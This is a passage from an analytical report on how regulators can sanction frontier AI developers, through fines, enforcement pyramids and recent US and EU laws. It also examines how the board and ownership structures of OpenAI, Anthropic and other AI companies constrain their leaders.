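In a settlement with a monitor, the company promises to reform and pays an outside expert to check its progress for several years, as HSBC did. The authority can start with less knowledge than if it designed the reforms itself, because the monitor supplies the rest. If the company breaks its promises, the authority can revive the case.

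Publicity means naming the violator and describing the breach. It costs an authority almost nothing and can affect executives even when it does not affect sales. *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), reports interviews which found that executives whose companies had been through scandals valued reputation for its own sake.

Forced divestiture requires a company to sell part of its business, as Congress required of TikTok's owner. It changes who controls an activity, so it can remove a conflict of interest that fines would leave in place. An authority could, for example, make a cloud provider sell its stake in an AI developer. The authority would need to know whether the separated businesses could survive and who could buy them, and the sale could take years.

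### The tools side by side

| Tool | Who bears the cost | Does it work if the company cannot pay? | Harm to users | What the authority must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | Shareholders | No | Little | That a breach occurred and roughly what it was worth |
| Daily penalty | Shareholders | No | Little | That the breach is continuing |
| Private lawsuit | Shareholders and insurers | Only up to its insurance | Little | Nothing, because claimants must prove the harm and its cause |
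| Order to change a product | The company, in extra work | Usually | Small to moderate | Which change would fix the fault |
| Order to withdraw a product | The company and its customers | Yes | Large if there is no substitute | That the danger outweighs the loss to users |
| Market ban | The company and its customers | Yes | Often the largest | That narrower measures would fail |
| Deletion of a model | The company and the model's users | Yes | Large if the model is in use | How the company built the model and where the copies are |
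| Personal liability | Executives | Yes | None directly | Who was responsible |
| Settlement with a monitor | Shareholders | Partly | Little | Enough to bring a case |
| Publicity | The company and its managers | Yes | None directly | Facts that will survive a challenge |
| Forced divestiture | Shareholders | Yes | Small, mostly during the sale | Which parts can operate alone and who could buy them |

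Fines, the tool lawmakers choose most readily, are easy to use but fail against a company that cannot pay. Mandatory insurance would make them effective against more companies. Withdrawals and bans do not depend on the company's wealth, but the harm to users can make them politically impossible. Personal liability and publicity avoid both problems, although each depends on facts a company can hide.

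### Why a severe last resort helps mild measures

Authorities rarely have to pick one tool, because they can use several in order. Regulators and academics long disagreed about where to begin. Most regulators believed in persuading companies, while most scholars of regulation believed in punishing them. Ayres and Braithwaite argue for doing both in sequence, with what they call an enforcement pyramid:

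1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil penalty, such as a fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. Temporary suspension of the company's licence
6. Permanent loss of the licence

The regulator begins with persuasion and moves up a step each time the company refuses to comply. If it complies, the regulator returns to persuasion. Most cases end at the first step, which is why the diagram is widest at the bottom. The steps can differ between industries.

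Severe enforcement steps work partly by changing what a company expects when it faces the mild ones. Suppose complying with a rule would cost a developer €400 million. The regulator can suspend the developer's main product, which would cost the developer €1 billion, but managers see only a 20% chance that the regulator will dare to. The expected cost of defiance is therefore €200 million, so the developer ignores a warning.

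If the regulator is certain to impose a €300 million fine before deciding on a suspension, the expected cost of defiance rises to €500 million, and the developer complies as soon as it gets the warning. Nobody pays the fine or loses the product. The fine alone would not have been enough, because €300 million is less than the cost of complying. The threat of suspension alone would have worked only if managers had put its chance above 40%. With the fine added, any chance above 10% is enough.

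Gaps between penalties weaken enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offences of rising seriousness and only two penalties, which suit the third and fourth. The public would consider both penalties too harsh for the two mildest offences, so these go unpunished. The penalty for the gravest offence is so light that a bold company may offend anyway and accept it. If a regulator can only shut a television station down, its penalty is too harsh for almost every breach.

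The case for starting gently depends on what motivates companies. The researchers concluded from interviews and observation in coal mines, nursing homes and drug companies that most companies obey most laws simply because they are laws. The same executive could put profit first in one meeting and duty first in the next. Treating such people as cheats makes them resentful and less willing to regulate themselves. Friendly inspectors also learn more. In American and Australian nursing homes, staff gave the inspection team a useful tip during almost every inspection.

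Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, adds a reason for persuasion that applies directly to AI. When technology changes quickly, detailed rules go out of date, so an authority has to persuade companies to follow the purpose of the law. Punishing companies for breaking the letter of an outdated rule would encourage them to look for loopholes.

He also describes "benign big guns", agencies that have enormous powers but hardly ever use them. A study of 96 Australian regulators found such agencies, including one that could take over banks and another that could close television stations. The study did not measure how well these agencies achieved their goals. Their restraint fits the theory, but it would also fit regulators who were too timid to act.

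### When the sequence breaks down

Escalation depends on the company and the regulator dealing with each other more than once. A company that expects only one encounter can cheat while the regulator is still relying on persuasion. This is a small problem with frontier developers, which release models repeatedly and cannot easily disappear.

Some companies have managers who are too incompetent or reckless to respond to incentives. A financial penalty would not change how such a company behaves, so Ayres and Braithwaite say the law needs sanctions that make further harm impossible, such as taking away its licence.

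Slowness is a bigger obstacle in AI. If each of the four steps from a warning letter to a suspension took six months, a case would last two years, and the developer would have replaced the disputed model several times by then. Starting with a warning letter is also wrong if the first breach could be a catastrophe, or if the developer is about to publish a model's weights. In those cases the authority needs the power to stop a release at once. It should reserve persuasion for faults that it can still correct afterwards.

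A regulator's threat to use its strongest sanction must also be believable, which is difficult when the sanction would interrupt a popular chatbot. Making that sanction harsher does not always help either. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research on political movements in which peaceful resistance succeeded twice as often as armed struggle, and a violent wing made peaceful campaigns less effective. Those movements were trying to change governments, so the finding does not transfer directly to fines and licences, but it does show that a more threatening approach is not always more effective.

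### What inspections achieve

Field studies give some idea of how companies respond to particular tools. California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected.

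Injury rates at the inspected businesses fell by 9.4% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (interval 8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or the businesses' chance of survival.

Although the study's title suggests an experiment, the researchers had to build their own comparison group because they did not know the full list from which the regulator had drawn its random sample. The US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore classed the design as non-experimental and rated the evidence as moderate. It still found the comparison convincing, because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

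### What publicity achieves

In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with large safety penalties. The cutoff was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this rule as a natural experiment. A workplace with a penalty just above the cutoff probably resembles one just below it, but is much more likely to appear in a press release. So any difference in how nearby workplaces behave afterwards is probably due to the publicity.

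After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, others in the same industry within about three miles went on to have 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release did. Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming* report that employers up to 50 kilometres away improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one.

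Employers improved only where unions were strong. Johnson concludes that they wanted to avoid costly responses from workers, who could use the bad publicity to make demands. The effect was also larger in places with healthy local newspapers, which were more likely to print the story.

### What escalating penalties achieve

The US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat polluters more severely than first offenders. It can designate a plant a high priority violator, which brings more inspections and higher fines until the plant fixes the problem. The 2019 draft of *Escalation of Scrutiny* gives the example of a Texas oil refinery that entered this status in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. A minor release the following year brought double the usual fine. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control and left the status in 2013.

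*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) examines the value of escalating fines for repeat offenders. It uses more than 2.5 million quarterly records from industrial plants between 2007 and 2013 to estimate how much inspections, fines, priority status and new equipment cost each plant. It then simulates a system in which repeat offenders pay the same fines as other violators. With total fines unchanged, pollution damage rises by 164%. Keeping the damage unchanged instead requires fines to rise by 519%.

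These are the strongest numbers in favour of the pyramid, but they come from a simulation, not from a trial in which a regulator stopped using escalation. The simulation also assumes that managers weigh future penalties against the cost of new equipment, which is the behaviour that would make escalation work.

### What punishment achieves on average

Single studies can mislead, so Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched for every study of how legal measures affect corporate offending and found 265 that qualified. They grouped the results by type of measure and calculated average effects.

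Punishment alone showed no consistent deterrent effect. Studies that combined several types of measure showed a small but consistent one for both individuals and companies. The average correlation for companies was 0.11, so the measures accounted for about 1% of the variation in offending. Of the 25 averages, 16 were in the direction of deterrence and four were statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that punishment fails. Most of the averages came from fewer than ten studies, and many of those studies could not establish whether the punishment or the offending came first. Regulators punish the worst offenders most, which can make punishment appear to cause offending even when it reduces offending.

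*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by the same group, used 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, and the results were inconsistent. Combined measures had better results, which Schell-Busey and colleagues connected to Braithwaite's strategy of escalation.

### Lessons for an industry of a few giants

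Escalation is probably the enforcement tool that transfers best from factories to AI developers. It depends on one regulator dealing repeatedly with the same company and keeping track of its record, which is easier with six frontier developers than with thousands of factories. But regulators can't assume the benefit would be the same size, because a refinery can buy equipment known to cut emissions, whereas an AI developer may not know how to remove a dangerous behaviour.

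Inspections should also be useful, since an authority could keep staff permanently at every frontier developer. But the Californian results may not carry over, because those businesses were small, each had a single site, and the inspectors were looking for familiar hazards. Injuries were common enough to count, but AI catastrophes would be too rare for anyone to measure a 9.4% fall. An authority would therefore have to track warning signs such as security failures and skipped tests.

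The estimate that one press release had the effect of 210 inspections applies least well to AI developers, because it depended on many nearby employers reading the local news. A press release about one frontier developer can influence only about five others, and their executives would probably have heard the news already. The reason the press releases worked is more likely to apply. Employers feared how their workers would react, and AI developers depend on researchers who would be hard to replace. Publicity about a safety breach may therefore have the most effect when the company's own staff care about it.

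A small industry also suits an authority that has few lawyers. Suppose two developers can each gain 2 by breaking a rule, the penalty is 3, and the authority can bring only one case a year. If both break the rule, each faces a 50% chance of punishment and an expected loss of 1.5, which is less than the gain. The authority could instead announce that it will always pursue company A first. A would then be certain to lose 3 if it broke the rule, so it complies. That leaves B as the only possible target, so B complies too, and the authority has no case to bring. The plan works only if the authority can reliably detect violations and the companies believe its announcement, and A may complain of unfair treatment.

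### The EU's AI Act

Few authorities yet have a full set of tools to use against AI developers. The European Commission comes closest. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, with stricter rules for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

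The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, open a formal dialogue with the developer, and make the developer's promises binding. Its strongest powers let it require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It began with one of its milder powers, sending information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further.

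Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Because the cap is based on the previous year, it lags behind the revenue of fast-growing companies. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $120 million. In the third quarter of 2026, the company earned that much in 16 hours. A fine imposed in 2027 could be many times larger.

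The same cap makes the top of the EU's pyramid, the Commission's power to demand a model's withdrawal, weaker than it looks, because the Act's penalty for ignoring such a demand is also a fine. For the developer with a turnover of €30 billion, obeying a three-month withdrawal would cost €3 billion, while defying it would cost at most €900 million. Open defiance would still be risky, since it could bring further fines and drive away business customers.

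### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on companies' own safety plans. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

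Braithwaite would call this enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and the state punishes it for breaking them. It is the second step of another pyramid he proposes, this one for whole industries, which runs from pure self-regulation up to detailed government rules with automatic punishment. The arrangement suits a technology that lawmakers do not fully understand. But it also lets a developer avoid a breach by weakening its framework, although the developer must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

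The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law provides the milder sanctions of an enforcement pyramid but few of the severe ones, and it gives the state no specific power to stop a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's first version would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. The final version dropped that prohibition and followed California's law more closely. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

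Other states are following. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill on frontier models in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. State politicians have also tried persuasion. On 3 September, nine days before Amodei called for a slowdown, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues made a similar appeal in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (2026).

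### State attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce these laws, but older consumer protection laws may give them more power over AI developers. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of a million misled users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges usually impose much less, but they can also order a company to change its conduct, a remedy SB 53 does not mention.

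In June 2026, 42 attorneys general opened a joint investigation into OpenAI, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). New York subpoenaed the company for documents on advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, the treatment of children and older people, its models and its internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

Joint investigations let states share the cost of lawyers and experts, and make it harder for a company to play one state off against another. In 1998, 46 states reached a settlement with the largest tobacco companies worth about $206 billion over 25 years, which also restricted how the companies could advertise. The OpenAI inquiry began days after the company had filed confidentially to go public. A company going public has to tell investors about serious legal risks, so even an unproven case can affect its plans.

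### Federal proposals and the dispute over state laws

The federal government has no comparable law for frontier models. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of models before their release (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The government can also use drastic powers designed for other purposes, such as the supply chain designation that the Pentagon gave Anthropic. It has few of the intermediate steps that an enforcement pyramid needs.

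Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed to fill the gap in September 2026. Their bill would create an AI safety board in the Department of Commerce and require developers to share new models with the government before releasing them. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that Schatz, Warner and a colleague tried to force a vote on it. Mills reports penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a violation lasting a year would cost a developer about $91 million, or half a day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The government's early access to models might therefore matter more than the penalties.

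A separate bill from Warner would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the bill's penalty at no less than $100,000 for each day a non-compliant model remains available. This minimum would prevent officials from reducing the penalty to a token sum.

Several other proposals would combine federal rules with limits on state ones. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft sets penalties of $1 million per violation. Jay Obernolte, one of its two sponsors, followed it in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (US House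 of Representatives, 2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI. Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version in September. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), their draft would give developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws.

Congress had passed none of these by early December 2026, so the state laws stood. President Trump had tried to restrain them in December 2025 with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Unlike an act of Congress, an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed each federal attempt to restrain state laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase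 State AI Laws* (2026). Senator Schatz's office has announced a bill that would repeal the order. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing after November's midterm elections, although the new Congress could bring a federal standard closer.

The wording of any override would determine which tools the states lose. According to Mills, the House draft would suspend state laws on how companies develop AI but let states regulate how people use it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly concern development, so they would be the most exposed. The 42-state investigation, which concerns how OpenAI treats its users, would be more likely to survive.

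## Ownership and board structures meant to restrain AI companies

Most laws on frontier AI are new, and their fines are small relative to the companies' revenues, so much of the restraint on a developer has to come from its own directors and owners. OpenAI and Anthropic have each built an unusual structure for this purpose. How well each works depends on who can remove the company's leaders, who can stop a release, and who can change the rules that grant those powers.

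### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI. Investors in the for-profit subsidiary could not vote for directors, their returns were capped, and the company advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and nobody had the legal power to dismiss the directors.

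Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair, and he resigned the same day. Their first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, soon signed the staff's letter demanding Altman's return, and Sutskever signed it three days after voting for the dismissal.

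The directors did not control what made the company valuable. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers, held a licence to its technology and had offered its staff jobs, so it could have rebuilt much of the company itself. Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. According to press reports, Toner told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That may have been a fair reading of the nonprofit's duties, but it gave the staff another reason to leave.

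The board also gave the staff no examples of Altman's lack of candour. In May 2024, Toner offered some, saying the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, replied that the independent review had not traced the dismissal to concerns about product safety. If Toner is right about the launch, the board could not have stopped OpenAI's most important release because it did not know about it in advance.

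Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left when he returned, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

### What the 2025 settlement changed

In December 2024, OpenAI announced its first reorganisation plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated that plan and its successor for a year and a half. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists the concessions he obtained, including that OpenAI would prioritise safety and use its charitable assets for their intended purpose. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

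Under the settlement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that the chief executive has approved but cannot force a release, so it can only make the company more cautious. OpenAI also has to tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is much weaker because most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board. If the committee halted a profitable model and the company's directors let the release go ahead anyway, the Foundation could remove them, but most of those voting would be voting on their own removal.

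The attorneys general addressed part of this problem by requiring the chair of the safety committee to stay off the company's board and giving OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who don't sit on it. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, the month before the deadline. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Directors who serve on both boards still easily outnumber those who don't.

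In defense of its first year, OpenAI can point to these appointments and to Altman's promise not to go public in 2026 because of unfinished safety work. Critics point to the overlapping boards and to the dismissal of three safety researchers in October. Aprill said of the directors who sit on both boards that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said that outsiders struggle to judge how well a company is governed because it has to publish so little. If a committee never halted a release, the public record would not show whether it was satisfied with the company's precautions or unwilling to confront management.

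The settlement could also change. One critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

A commercial owner can get around a mission board it disagrees with, as Unilever did with the board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021, that board decided to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there, and a judge refused to block the deal. OpenAI's Foundation is in a stronger position because it can replace the company's directors, whereas Ben & Jerry's board could not replace Unilever's, but the Foundation would still have to be willing to use that power.

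### Anthropic's trust and founders

A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, while the company's seven founders dominate other shareholder votes. Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to elect a growing number of directors. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'.

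Anthropic's October prospectus describes five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
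| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Classes F and T each consist of a single share. The founders' share separates control from ownership almost completely. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. Neither issuing more stock nor giving stock away reduces the founders' 50.1%. A gift of stock does not necessarily transfer its votes either, because Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

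A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote before they can use this power. If they cannot, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a 60–40 vote among Class A shareholders would also split the founders' votes 60–40. Public investors, who normally cannot affect the result, would then decide it. Amazon and Google would still have no say, because their shares carry no votes.

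The board has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them, although one of the four needs an additional approval, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports. The founders' share is enough to fill the other three. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The trust has five places and four sitting trustees:

- Neil Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation
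- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Three trustees form a majority whether or not the fifth place is filled, so three people can choose most of the directors of a company worth more than $1 trillion. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to choose the first trustees, which Frazier thought could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trustees must also give a committee of the board advance notice of new appointments. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require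 such a committee to be independent, but they exempt companies in which one holder controls the board.

Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop a release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, while *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) helps reconcile the two. It found that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask their directors to prevent the action, and replace any who refused.

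Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that required management to defer to the board before releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's settlement is much clearer on this point.

### Who can override the trust

When Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experiment. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

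That objection was still relevant in 2026. A law paper that Fortune covered in June called Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In October, loops searched Anthropic's charter for a way to override the trustees and found none. The charter required both the trustees' agreement and supermajorities of other shareholders to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one. From this, loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

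The public listing changed whose votes matter. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares are meant for such votes. Before the prospectus came out, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Frazier says changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties.

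If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is now well protected from outsiders but less so from insiders. A hedge fund that wanted faster growth could not remove the trustees, however many shares it bought. The founders might be able to remove them if they could persuade their own staff, even though the trust's main task is to choose the people who supervise the founders.

The founders' power ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds their share. The trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share lapses, directors will serve three-year terms, and about a third of them will come up for election each year. A hostile buyer of Anthropic could then win only the seats that the trust does not fill. Even if the trust were also gone, the buyer would need two annual elections to replace four of seven directors, because at most three seats would come up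 each year.

### A dispute over one release

Suppose the trust's four directors want to delay a model by three months for more safety tests, and the founders want to release it. If the other three directors side with the founders, the board votes four to three for the delay.

This majority is fragile because it requires all four of the trust's directors to agree. They owe their duties to the company and do not take instructions from the trustees, so they could judge the evidence differently. If each had an independent 80% chance of supporting the delay, all four would support it only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

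An empty seat can also change the result of a vote. On 7 October 2026, according to loops, one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May. With that seat empty, the vote would have been three to three. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei, one of the founders who wanted the release, would have decided the matter.

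Suppose all four seats are full and the board approves the three-month delay. The founders cannot dismiss the four directors, since only the trust can do that. They could ask the employees to help them override the trust, but organising a vote would take time, and the delay might end before there was a result. An override is a more serious threat to a lasting correction, such as a decision to replace Amodei.

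The employees would therefore have great influence over a long dispute. At OpenAI in 2023, they overwhelmingly supported the chief executive. Anthropic's staff might not, because many joined for the company's approach to safety, but they also own its shares. They could put pressure on the directors without any vote by threatening to leave with the founders.

The founders may also be the more cautious side. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and none of the four trustees made their name in AI. If they chose directors who gave more weight to revenue, the same four votes could be used to press reluctant founders to release a model. The narrower power of OpenAI's safety committee has an advantage here, because control of a board can make a company bolder as well as more careful.

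### Founder control and ordinary companies

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, so he can replace any director who opposes him. When he bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, he negotiated the deal largely alone and brought in the board when it was almost complete. He could halt a dangerous model quickly, but if he chose to release one, neither the directors nor the other shareholders could stop him for long.

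Musk has similar power at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. His record also shows how easily a controlling founder can change the rules. xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, legally committed to the public good, but had dropped that status by May 2024. Musk moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, shortly after a Delaware judge struck down his Tesla pay package. Delaware's highest court later restored the package, but SpaceX stayed in Texas.

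Google's founders, Page and Brin, together hold about 51% of Alphabet's votes, so neither has a majority alone, and a hired chief executive runs the company. Google DeepMind has no independent board. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to negotiate a separate legal structure that would have given them more control over powerful AI. As a subsidiary, DeepMind needed its owner's agreement, and Google ended the talks in 2021, according to press reports at the time.

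Microsoft has the most conventional arrangement. Its shareholders can replace the board by majority vote, but the largest are fund managers who rarely try. They would be more likely to act over a long fall in profits than over a risk to the public.

| Company | Who can remove the directors | Who can stop a release | Who can change the structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The Foundation | The chief executive, the board or the Foundation's safety committee | OpenAI and the Foundation, within the terms agreed with the attorneys general |
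| Anthropic | The trust for four seats; usually the founders for three | The chief executive or a majority of the board | Several parties together; founders and employees can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, through his votes and his choice of directors |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Musk | Musk, through his votes and his choice of directors |
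| Alphabet (Google) | Page and Brin, if they agree | The chief executive or the board | The board, with Page and Brin's votes |
| Microsoft | Shareholders | The chief executive or the board | The board and a majority of shareholders |

### Amoral drift

OpenAI and Anthropic both designed their structures to limit the influence of profit-seeking shareholders. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave a theoretical reason for doing this. They argued that public companies tend to give up their social commitments over time, even when their shareholders care about those commitments, and they called this "amoral drift."

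Suppose a company with a million shares is worth $100 a share if it operates cleanly. A buyer offers $110 a share because it plans to cut costs by polluting, which would do $30 of damage per share to other people. The shareholders count a dollar of harm to others as half as bad as losing a dollar themselves. A single owner of the whole company would refuse the offer, because the gain would be $10 a share and the owner would count the harm as a loss of $15 a share.

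Someone with only 100 shares, by contrast, makes an extra $1,000 by selling and hardly feels responsible for the pollution, because one small holding will almost never decide whether the bid succeeds. Everyone else reasons the same way, so the company ends up with an owner that most of them would have rejected. Directors who expect such a bid may start polluting first to keep their jobs. Others may pollute even without a bid, because they believe the law requires them to maximise the value of the shares.

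Hart and Zingales suggested several protections, including commitments in the charter, shares with unequal voting rights, and boards like those of charitable foundations. All of these take power from ordinary shareholders. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted versions of all three.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that these protections guard against the wrong people, because employees and suppliers paid in equity can also push a company towards profit. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" and considers AI companies especially exposed because such companies depend heavily on scarce talent and on the resources of large technology companies. Its main example is Altman's reinstatement, when OpenAI's investors had no votes but its staff and Microsoft could still defeat the board.

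Anthropic's suppliers came to own more of the company when it went public. Zinner reports that seven companies bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the public offering, and that five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. One of the five, Broadcom, supplies equipment, offers loans to pay for it and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. None of these shares carries a vote on general matters.

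Contracts can give suppliers influence that their shares do not. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Under terms like these, a decision by Anthropic to slow down could delay money it was counting on to meet its computing commitments.

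Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The listing also made Anthropic less dependent on suppliers' money for now. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the sales, and Google's and AMD's purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash that the two companies cannot withhold.

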